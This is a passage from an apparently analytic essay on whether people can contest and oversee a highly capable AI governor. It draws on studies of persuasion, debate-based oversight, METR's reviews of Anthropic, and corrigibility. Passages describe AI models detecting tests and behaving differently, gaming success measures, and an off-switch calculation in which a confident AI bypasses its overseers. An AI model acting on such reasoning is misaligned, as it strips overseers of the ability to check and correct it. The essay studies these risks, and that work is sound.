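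A low rate of changes does not prove that review is a formality. If the profile was wrong in only 0.5 percent of cases, the clerks may have caught every mistake. If it was wrong in 5 percent, they missed at least 88 percent of the mistakes, even if every change they made was correct. The 0.58 percent rate alone does not show which is true, so an auditor would have to take a random sample of cases, have someone decide them without seeing the computer's answer, and compare the results.

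Overriding an algorithm more often does not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined American judges who could override an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events.

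Letting the affected person speak is useful as well as courteous, because a reviewer who has only the computer's data and its answer has little basis for correcting that answer. The person affected may know that an employer reported the wrong dates, or that an arrest in the file belongs to someone with the same name. For the challenge to work, the reviewer needs time to check the claim and must be able to change the decision without risking her job. She must also be able to recognize the computer's error, which is easier with a misreported date than with a judgment that weighs hundreds of factors.

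## An AI governor far more capable than the people it governs

A tribunal that cannot follow a computer's risk score can, in principle, call a statistician who can. Rost considers a governor that no statistician could check, because it understands the matters it decides far better than any person or institution does. No such system governs anything today, and Rost does not predict that one will. The case differs from those discussed so far, in which the overseers could have understood the governor's mistakes if they had looked. The Dutch judges were always able to consider whether it was fair to reclaim a whole year's allowance, though they took years to do so.

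### Every legal limit in place

Rost argues that theories of government rest on a rarely stated assumption that governors and the governed are roughly comparable in what they can understand. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if all reasonable citizens could accept the principles behind it, so citizens must be able to follow the reasons officials give. Pettit's theory requires citizens to recognize when the state is treating them arbitrarily. Central bankers know far more about money than most voters do, but a parliament can hire economists who know nearly as much.

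To see what happens when the assumption fails, Rost imagines a favourable case. An AI system far more capable than any human institution in most matters of government receives a limited task, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Elected bodies retain full authority over everything they have not handed to it. Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate at regular intervals. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to fulfil this mandate. Rost thinks the design of the institutions around it would hardly matter if it were pursuing goals of its own.

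People formally have more control over this governor than over most human ones, but they may be unable to judge when to use it. Suppose the system orders a country to halve its fishing catch for three years. The country objects, and an oversight council with the power to overrule the system asks for its reasons. The system gives the council a model of the ocean with thousands of interacting variables. The members can't find a mistake in the model, but they can't rule one out. They can either defer to the system or overrule it without knowing whether they are right.

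People can keep their legal powers over an AI governor and still lose control over how it governs. If they always defer to it, the power to overrule it remains in the constitution and the renewal votes take place on time, but no objection changes anything. If they overrule it at random, many decisions change, but a well-founded objection has no better chance of succeeding than a foolish one.

The council might behave like this even if the system were less capable than its members believed, because a reputation for superhuman judgment could be enough to silence overseers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorization among relative equals, and asks who would be "qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent".

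### Checks that fail together

Rost tests the imagined arrangement against six requirements from political theory and AI safety research.

| Requirement | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for decisions? | Fails, and political theory has no answer yet |
| Accountability | Must the governor explain itself and face consequences? | In doubt, but better technology might help |
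| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | In doubt, but better technology might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and political theory has no answer yet |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Could the rest of government cope if it broke down? | Fails, but better institutions might help |

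Rost's most important finding is that legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all weaken at once under the AI governor, because each depends on overseers who can judge the governor. When one check on a central bank weakens, the others still work because legislators can judge for themselves whether the bank has met its inflation target. They could not judge the AI governor for themselves, follow its explanations, ask it useful questions or know when to punish it.

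A large capability gap could weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, detection, a fair hearing and an effective remedy each had a probability of 0.8. The governor expected to lose 51.2 through misconduct that would gain it 20, so it behaved. The gap could lower all three probabilities. People may not recognize a bad decision, a court may not understand the evidence against it, and officials may not dare to reverse it when they cannot predict the consequences.

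If one of the chances falls by half, to 0.4, the expected loss is 25.6, and misconduct still does not pay. If two fall by half, the expected loss is 12.8, and misconduct pays. If all three fall by half, the expected loss is 6.4, less than a third of the gain.

Nobody has measured these chances for an AI governor, and halving them is an arbitrary choice. The formula also describes a governor who is tempted by a gain and afraid of losing office, while Rost's AI is trying to do its job and may not care about staying in office. But the three chances still matter because such a governor can make honest mistakes, and their product is the chance that someone notices a mistake and gets it corrected. That chance falls from 51 percent to 26 percent if one of the three is halved, and to about 6 percent if all three are.

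The illustration also treats the chances as fixed, though the governor could change them. A well-meaning AI might report its own errors, which would make detection much more likely. People would then depend on its continued willingness to report them, as a slave depends on a kind master.

### Giving power away one vote at a time

Rost's governor starts with a narrow mandate, which Rost expects to grow. Legislators who see the system succeed in one field may vote to give it another. The system may exceed its powers in an emergency, and if it succeeds, people will be inclined to approve what it did. Mandates also rarely have clear boundaries. For example, a system responsible for climate policy could find good reasons to decide about farming, housing and trade.

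An AI governor can gain power through ordinary votes, without a crisis or a breach of the law. Suppose each vote transfers a tenth of parliament's remaining powers to the governor. After ten votes, parliament has 35 percent of the powers it started with, and after twenty it has 12 percent. A majority approves every transfer, and each one may improve the policy it covers. But legislators consider the transfers one at a time, and no single transfer leaves parliament unable to govern.

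Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines how a country might reach this point. An AI called Landru begins by proposing laws. Its proposals are so good that politicians stop developing their own. Years later, one politician ignores its advice, with bad results, and the outraged public votes in a referendum to follow Landru automatically. People act sensibly at every step, given what they can see. But by then, politicians have not made policy on their own for years, so voters have little recent experience of the alternative.

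Regular renewal of the mandate is supposed to prevent this, but it helps only if somebody else could do the work. Britain's departure from the European Union showed that a country can take back powers it delegated decades earlier, though with difficulty. In 2016 Britain had hardly any experienced trade negotiators, because European officials had negotiated on its behalf since the 1970s. It could recruit them from elsewhere, but a country that had let an AI run its pension system for 40 years might find that nobody anywhere still knew how to run one.

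Ancient Rome limited the same danger by capping the terms of emergency dictators at six months. One of them, Cincinnatus, is said to have resigned after 16 days in 458 BC. Rost points out that such a dictator lived among people who expected him to step down and could make him suffer if he didn't. An AI governor might face no comparable pressure.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens' work

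Voters who had delegated too much might still have influence if the state needed their money and labor. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that much of people's power over governments has always come from the state's need for them to pay taxes, staff offices, and serve as police and soldiers, rather than from voting. Even a dictator who treats citizens badly enough loses revenue, and soldiers may refuse to act against the communities they come from.

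If AI systems did most of the work, taxes on their profits could replace taxes on wages, and machines could replace many soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state with countries funded by oil revenue, which can therefore be less responsive to their citizens. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring what people wanted. Sharing out the profits would not restore citizens' leverage, because if everyone lived on a state income, they would need the government much more than it needed them.

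Governments obey courts and election results partly because they fear that citizens will act together against them, as in Weingast's model. A security force that did not depend on citizens would remove that fear, however well people coordinated, and so would weaken contestation even where courts and elections still worked.

Political rights can outlast a government's need for the people who hold them. Norway struck oil in 1969 and remained democratic, although it was already a stable democracy and kept taxing its citizens heavily. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, yet politicians court them because they vote. But governments and pensioners both still rely on working citizens, so these examples cannot show what would happen if the state needed almost no one to work.

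Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, each change reinforces the next and nothing counteracts them. Jedlička argues that people and technologies shape each other, and that people may organize against AI because of what they expect it to do, long before it happens.

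This is a convincing criticism of the forecast, since a decline that takes decades leaves time for many elections and strikes. It is a weaker criticism of the argument about leverage. Strikes and protests work largely because a state or an employer needs the people taking part, so opponents would have to succeed while those people were still needed.

### Whether the governor could persuade its overseers

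Citizens and legislators can judge a governor only if they can form their own view of it. An AI that explained its decisions very persuasively might shape that view. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested how much current AI systems can change people's minds, with very different results.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Participants then exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI systems also beat professional fundraisers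 by 5.9 points. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

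For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks such as planning trips and looking things up. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. On a broader three-question measure, the effect was small but statistically significant. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted support for the payment by 21 points.

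The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people secretly. Forty percent of the people in that group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. When it did come up, the chatbot remarked on it only briefly. Users still rated this chatbot as slightly more biased than an ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately kept the chatbot restrained and assigned its task only through written instructions, so a determined company might achieve more.

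These results make it less likely that an AI governor could quietly steer a whole population through everyday conversation, where a chatbot has to wait for its user to mention the economy. They are less reassuring about an oversight committee, which has to ask the governor to explain its decisions. The committee's hearings would resemble the long, open conversations in which AI was most persuasive.

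The comparison is imperfect because the participants in both experiments were members of the public who heard one side of a question and had no staff to check facts, whereas a committee could call opposing witnesses. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that would not help a committee that voted the same afternoon. And the AI systems in these experiments were much less capable than the governor Rost imagines, so a committee might find that governor harder to resist.

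### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Critics can accuse Rost of building the conclusion into the premises. Rost takes requirements from theories that expect citizens to understand and contest their governors, and applies them to a governor defined as beyond citizens' understanding, so it is unsurprising that the governor fails to meet them.

Rost replies that existing institutions meet the same requirements to varying degrees. Central banks, for example, largely satisfy accountability, while secret sentencing software partly fails on legitimacy. Rost adds that the AI governor's failure is informative because it exposes an assumption that political theorists had never needed to examine.

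This answers the charge that the test is rigged against every unelected body, but a narrower version of the charge remains. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the governor well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks that need such an evaluation fail together by definition. The finding is therefore only that if a gap in ability destroys people's capacity to judge a governor, it disables several protections at once. The definition cannot show that a more capable AI would create such a gap. For example, a calculator is far better at arithmetic than any accountant, but an accountant can still catch a wrongly entered figure.

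In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) looks for early signs of the problem in six present-day arrangements, from the oversight of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. Legitimacy and non-domination showed strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. The evidence is weak because Rost alone assigned the ratings. The voluntary commitments cover some of the most capable systems but are also the weakest rules in the sample. Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of a capability gap from that of bad design, and offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

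### Hidden reasons and reasons nobody could follow

How often overseers would be unable to judge an AI governor depends on whether its reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible, a distinction Rost draws. Reasoning is opaque when it is hidden or when nobody can read it yet. The secret formula behind the COMPAS sentencing program is opaque, but a statistician could assess it if the company disclosed it. Reasoning is incomprehensible when people could not follow it even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but it is not incomprehensible, because a patient reader can work through it. Rost allows that if an AI governor's reasoning were only opaque, better research tools could solve the problem of legitimacy.

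Rost expects such a governor to be incomprehensible, because a system restricted to reasoning people can follow would lose the advantage that justified appointing it. This is the most doubtful step in the argument. An AI might be better than people because it works faster, remembers more or considers more possibilities, and people might still be able to check its conclusions. A timetable for a school with 100 teachers is very hard to devise, but anyone can check whether it puts a teacher in two rooms at once. The persuasion experiments modestly support this view. The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, so that advantage probably did not come from arguments beyond human understanding.

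Too much information can also defeat oversight. If the reasons for a decision fill a million pages, no committee will finish reading them before the decision takes effect, even if they are public and clearly written. Disclosure may also fail if the system behaves differently when people are examining it. Rost notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, and that access to a model's internal data and training records does not solve this.

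### A vote on decisions that people can explain

Slater would allow an AI to write laws if the public could vote on them and learn the reasons for them. In the story of Landru, Slater assumes that the laws are excellent and what well-informed citizens would have chosen. Something is still missing, as it would be for an employer whose assistant made all the employer's important decisions correctly. Slater argues that people want to author their own lives, and that a society governs itself only if its members authorize the decisions that shape it. Slater uses "authorize" to cover approving particular policies as well as choosing who governs.

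A single referendum handing everything to Landru would not amount to self-government, which has to continue over time. The public needs regular votes and enough information to understand what it is approving. Slater requires only that some people can understand the AI's explanation and explain it to the rest.

This is a reasonable standard, and it agrees with Rost on the hardest case, since a vote on reasons that nobody could understand would not count. But it depends heavily on the people doing the explaining. If Landru supplied the explanation, they would need to know whether it gave the real reasons for the policy, and participants in the persuasion experiments were bad at noticing false claims. A vote on each law also gives a pensioner no way to correct an error in her own pension. Slater's proposal would do more to give people a say in policy than to help them challenge how it is later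 applied to them.

### Trusting a track record

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a justification of authority, the service conception, that does not require people to understand the authority's reasoning. He defended and revised it in *The Problem of Authority*. On this view, an authority is legitimate if people act more successfully on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. A captain who wants to avoid hidden rocks should obey a harbour pilot, even if the pilot explains nothing. Raz limited this to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, which excludes choices such as whom to marry.

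People must also be able to know that an authority meets these conditions. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, describes this as being able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, and criticizes Raz's theory for relying on it. Captains can easily form such beliefs about the harbour pilot by counting the wrecks.

Rost considers a track record the most promising basis for an AI governor's authority but sees two difficulties. A powerful governor changes the world in which people judge it, so they can't easily tell what would have happened without it. It may also understand the measures of its success well enough to improve the official figures without improving what they are supposed to measure.

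### If the AI governs better

Those who care only about results, as Arneson does, can make the stronger claim that if an AI reliably gave people better health, fairer courts and fewer wars than any elected government, letting people overrule it would only make their lives worse. Rost takes this argument seriously, and Robodebt gives it some support. Hardly any of the scheme's victims appealed, so a government that made a tenth as many mistakes would have helped far more of them than a better tribunal.

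Rost replies that even people who judge a governor purely by results need a way to know the results. They need a standard that the governor does not control and a way to notice when the governor falls short of it. If the capability gap is large enough, the AI might be the only one able to tell whether the chosen measures captured what people cared about, and its overseers would have to take its word that it had succeeded.

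This reply is persuasive for only some kinds of decision. Judging outcomes is often much easier than following reasoning. Suppose an AI decides a million benefit claims a year. Inspectors could check a random sample of 1,000 by hand against payslips and rent agreements. They would expect to find about 20 mistakes if the AI was wrong in 2 percent of cases, and about 50 if it was wrong in 5 percent. They could tell the difference without knowing how the AI reached its decisions. Claimants could help find mistakes too, since they know facts about their own cases, such as whether they worked in a given month.

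A governor's record on rare disasters is much harder to judge. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 1 percent a year, and an AI governor claims to have cut it to half a percent. The chance of fifty years without one would be 78 percent if the claim were true and 61 percent if the AI had achieved nothing. Even if its policies had raised the danger to 1.5 percent a year, the chance would still be 47 percent. After fifty years without a pandemic, people would therefore have little evidence for deciding whether to renew its mandate. Rost's examples of tasks for such a governor include watching for threats to human survival, where a track record would be least informative.

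Many decisions fall between these extremes because their results are slow to appear or hard to see. People can judge such results without matching the governor's intelligence if they can measure them independently. Flint's residents could see that their water was brown, but they needed independent researchers to detect the lead. If one AI had run both the water supply and the laboratories, perhaps nobody could have contradicted it.

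## Ways to keep challenges effective against an AI governor

Independent laboratories would help people detect an AI governor's mistakes, but a challenge also needs a fair hearing and an effective remedy. Nobody has tried to provide all three under an AI governor, so the evidence comes from weaker AI systems, human institutions and experiments.

### Records that outsiders can check

An AI governor should record the data and reasons behind each decision somewhere it cannot alter them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) also proposes that people get a short letter explaining the reasons in plain language when a decision has serious consequences.

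Such letters could become a formality because a capable system could write a convincing explanation unrelated to how it had decided. Reviewers can test the explanation without understanding the system. If the letter gives a high income as the reason for a refusal, they can lower the income in a copy of the file, rerun the decision and see whether the answer changes. Since some AI models can recognize a test, reviewers would have to mix the altered files into the system's ordinary work.

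The reviewers also need to be independent of whoever built the system. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published one such review in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a claim by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through pursuing aims nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

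METR's reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company monitored its models less well than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders learned something they could not have found out themselves, but they have to trust METR's account. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR has since gained more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact confidential details. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,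 though METR was free to disclose the removal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, concludes that the risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the redacted material could help other developers move faster, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would be a sensible compromise, similar to the one the EU's top court adopted for trade secrets in credit scoring.

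Outside review can improve a company's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff gathering records for METR found an incident that an earlier internal search had missed. After reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, but METR cannot compel the company to do anything. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a medical AI device goes on sale and can later withdraw its authorization, which is partly why Rost rates accountability there as strong.

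### Getting a case heard

In Albania and Hungary, narrow rules on standing kept out people with serious objections. Such rules would do even more damage under an AI governor, because its mistakes may be visible only across many cases. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 2 percent of applicants in general but 10 percent of those who work for several employers. A single refused applicant could not see this difference, but an association that examined 300 applications from such workers would find about 30 wrongful refusals where it expected 6.

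*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) argues for letting groups bring such challenges. Cohen and Suzor write about AI companies rather than governments, but their reasons apply to both. Groups can share money and expertise, and they need sources of information that the organization they are challenging does not control. They also describe how participation becomes a formality. Companies tend to consult the public quickly on narrow questions, after making the main choices, and then decide for themselves which recommendations are feasible.

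The burden of proof matters more when the governor knows far more than the challenger. If the challenger must prove a mistake, a governor whose reasoning nobody can follow will almost always win. If the governor must instead justify its decision with evidence the forum can check, it loses whenever it cannot do so. This rule would give challengers little protection if the forum accepted the governor's own predictions as proof. It would also lead the forum to reverse some correct decisions. Suppose people challenge 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong and another 100 are right but cannot be shown to be right. A strict forum would reverse all 150. Reversing 100 correct decisions to catch 50 wrong ones may be acceptable for evictions, but probably not for orders to contain an epidemic.

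A successful appeal may also come too late unless enforcement is suspended until the appeal is decided. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off a family's welfare payments, although it recognized that the state might never recover money paid to people who then lost. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let officials stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because disability decisions relied more on medical documents. German law suspends most official orders when someone challenges them, but an authority can order immediate enforcement if it considers the matter urgent. An AI governor with that power could find good reasons to call everything urgent, so a court should decide whether a matter is urgent.

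### Judging a stronger system with AI help

A tribunal may hear the right case in time and still not understand it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than either. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments written by an AI model, and chose again. In one condition, they questioned a single AI adviser that defended either the true or the false statement. In the others, two copies of the model argued against each other. About half of the participants started with a mistaken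 view of the general topic, so many of their first answers were wrong.

| Help that participants received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Two AI debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Two AI debaters, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Two AI debaters, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement, while the single adviser gave no benefit. The voting results come from combining individual answers afterwards. Discussing the debate in groups added nothing. These results favour a tribunal whose members hear both sides and vote separately, but they hardly justify confidence in it. After a debate, more than four in ten individuals still chose the wrong statement, compared with the half who would have done so by guessing.

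The oversight council in Rost's example can ask only the governor, much like the participants with one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments of this kind, many people made mistakes because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A second AI working for the challenger could point out what the first had left out.

Replacing the human judges with a cheaper AI would be risky. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but lowered the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments on programming and logic problems, a strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged whether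 the answer was right.

The critic helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes, and the judge tended to report the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a tribunal could reasonably copy the successful pairings by choosing a critic that finds errors better than its own members do, and checking the critic's findings. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single written critique might be enough.

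In all these experiments, the critic or opposing debater was about as capable as the system it challenged. A tenant whose AI is much weaker than the city's would not have that advantage. Elasky and colleagues also cite work by Engels and others in which debate and similar methods succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Debate may therefore narrow the capability gap but not close it.

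### Making a ruling matter

Robodebt's victims won hundreds of rulings that changed nothing for anyone else. Abiri proposes remedies that correct both the individual outcome and the rule that produced it. An AI governor could recheck every similar case within hours, so it would not have the usual excuse that this is too much work, but the forum hearing the challenge would still need the power to order the recheck.

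A narrow mandate limits what can go wrong before anyone intervenes. Each proposal to extend the mandate should list every power the legislature has already given the AI, so that the mandate doesn't grow unnoticed.

Mandates can also expire unless legislators renew them. This forces a decision, but legislators may not know what they are approving. In 2001 the US Congress gave the FBI wider access to business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, with an expiry date. Congress extended the power several times, including in 2011, while the government secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress banned the bulk collection when the power next came up for renewal, in 2015.

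Legislators can refuse renewal more easily if another system is ready to take over. Competing systems can also check one another if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different AI models from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but did not help panels made up of copies of one model. A city that bought three systems built on the same underlying model would therefore have little real competition among them.

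Finally, an override is unusable if nobody can do the work once the system is off, and skills may fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before the AI arrived. The study didn't randomly assign doctors, so other changes between the two periods may explain some of the decline.

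Occasional drills would probably not preserve much skill. It would be better to have people decide a random 5 percent of real cases without seeing the AI's answer. Their results would also provide a comparison for judging the AI's record. Rost fears that this comparison would be missing.

### A tenant refused a flat

Suppose a city lets an AI allocate 1,000 council flats a year. Marta, who lives in one damp room with her two children, applies for a larger flat and is refused. The refusal letter gives her priority score as 61 and the score she needed as 70. The system wrongly treated her as living alone because a school register lists the children at their father's address.

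At first, Marta has only a formal right of appeal. She does not know how many people the system has recorded as living with her, so she writes about the damp. The tribunal asks the system to justify the score and receives 90 pages covering 200 factors. Its members have an hour for the case and find that the system followed the correct procedure. The ruling comes after four months, and another family moved into the flat long before then. Even if a tribunal member had noticed the mistake, the ruling would have applied only to Marta.

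With the remedies in place, the letter lists the main facts behind her score and the 74 she would have scored if her children lived with her. She sees the mistake at once. A tenants' association uses its own AI, from a different developer, to search anonymized records of other refusals and finds 140 separated parents whose children the system may have placed at the wrong address. The association brings a group complaint.

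The city now has to prove where the children live, and its only evidence is the school register. Marta has letters from the children's doctor. Suspending the refusal would not house her, so the tribunal orders the city to hold a suitable flat for six weeks. A housing officer who still allocates some flats by hand confirms that the family qualifies. Marta gets the flat, and the city must stop relying on the register alone and recheck the 140 cases. When the system's mandate comes up for renewal, the council has a record of the mistake.

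These remedies work well here because anyone can understand where a child lives. Suppose instead that the facts are right, but the system gives the flat to another family because it predicts that this will prevent more homelessness over ten years. The association's AI predicts otherwise, and the tribunal cannot tell which is right. The city could defend the prediction by showing that the system's earlier predictions came true more often than the housing officers' did. If the city cannot show this, the tribunal should apply the council's published criteria. Marta might then win even though the system's prediction was correct, and the other family would lose a flat it needed more.

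### AI built to accept correction

All of this assumes that the system is corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility is hard to guarantee, because a system pursuing a goal usually achieves less of that goal if someone switches it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) showed that uncertainty can give an AI a reason to defer to people. In a hypothetical example, an AI considers a plan that is worth 10 to people if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is good. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2. The AI could instead ask a person who judges correctly 70 percent of the time and blocks any plan that looks bad. Asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20, or 1.8, so it is the better choice.

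If the AI is 95 percent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 8.5 and asking is worth only about 6.4. An AI that cared only about the result would now bypass the person. This reason to defer disappears when an AI is confident and much more reliable than its overseers, as it would be with a large capability gap.

Anthropic tries not to leave the matter to such calculations. In 2026 it published a "constitution", a long document describing how Claude should think and act, which the company uses in training. As the text stood in May 2026, Anthropic wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even to prevent someone else's far more dangerous attack with a biological weapon. The company admits that this has unattractive implications in some cases and accepts them for the sake of predictability. When Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should generally raise concerns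 or decline rather than take drastic action on its own.

Anthropic's constitution lists three questions for judging whether power is legitimate. The first is whether people gain or use it by a fair process, such as winning an election, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of the law. The second is accountability, or whether the power is "subject to meaningful checks" such as elections, courts, a free press and institutional oversight. The third is transparency. By these criteria, a fair election does not settle whether power is legitimate, since the winner might later escape every check.

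Anthropic also asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with them "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Claude's refusal is meant to replace that of soldiers and officials, which would no longer matter if machines did their work. But Claude must then judge which orders are illegitimate. Refusing by mistake would normally do less harm than helping with a seizure of power by mistake, but if AI systems ran most of a government, their refusals could paralyse it.

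The constitution sets out how Claude should behave but gives the people affected no way to enforce it. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objects that it contains no user rights, appeals, remedies or independent review. She belongs to the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Facebook's owner, Meta, so she is recommending something like her own institution. She concedes that the board's powers are sharply limited. Her objection is right when it comes to governing. A welfare agency that used Claude, for example, would have to get its appeals procedure from the law. Lawfare also asks whether outsiders who examine the constitution will have any real authority to change it.

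### Control by permission

If an AI governor obeys every ruling against it but could defy them all, then on Pettit's theory the people it governs are in the same position as the kindly master's slave. This is true however many appeals they win, because a trained willingness to obey is still a kind of goodwill. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to respect "appropriate" oversight, but a system able to resist might one day decide that its overseers were no longer appropriate.

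The opposing view is that all control over a powerful agent depends on somebody's willingness to comply. Court rulings, for example, hold because officials and soldiers carry them out. An AI's willingness to accept correction also differs from a master's kindness because people deliberately built it in. If people can test that willingness and restore it when it weakens, it is one of their means of control, just as brakes are for a driver even though they could fail.

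The second answer is convincing only while people can test and repair the AI without relying on what it tells them. METR's reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from its current models, so this condition is already hard to meet. People also need a fallback if the AI stops complying, such as control of the computers it runs on, another system, or staff who can take over. If only the company that trained the AI can test or repair it, the company has control, and the public can challenge the AI only with the company's permission.

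### What the remedies cost

Holding a flat for six weeks in each of 100 appeals would keep the equivalent of about 12 flats empty all year. Other families would wait longer, including some in worse conditions than Marta's. Shapiro's objection also applies again if appeals suspend decisions, because an appeal that stops a decision is a temporary veto, and people with money can file several in a row.

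AI tools make complaining easier for everyone, so a property company that opposed a new housing estate could file thousands of well-written objections overnight. A tribunal could hear similar complaints together, and suspend a decision only when the complaint is plausible and the decision would cause permanent harm. Public funding for challengers' AI tools would help tenants more than property companies, which can already afford such tools.

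In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that adding procedure often fails to make government agencies more legitimate or protect them from capture by special interests, though American lawyers often assume it does both. Extra requirements make it harder for agencies to act, which helps those who want nothing to change, and well-organized industries are best able to exploit each new step. Bagley thinks people's acceptance of an agency depends heavily on whether it does its job competently, promptly and fairly. He would keep procedure, but he wants its defenders to show that particular requirements do more good than harm.

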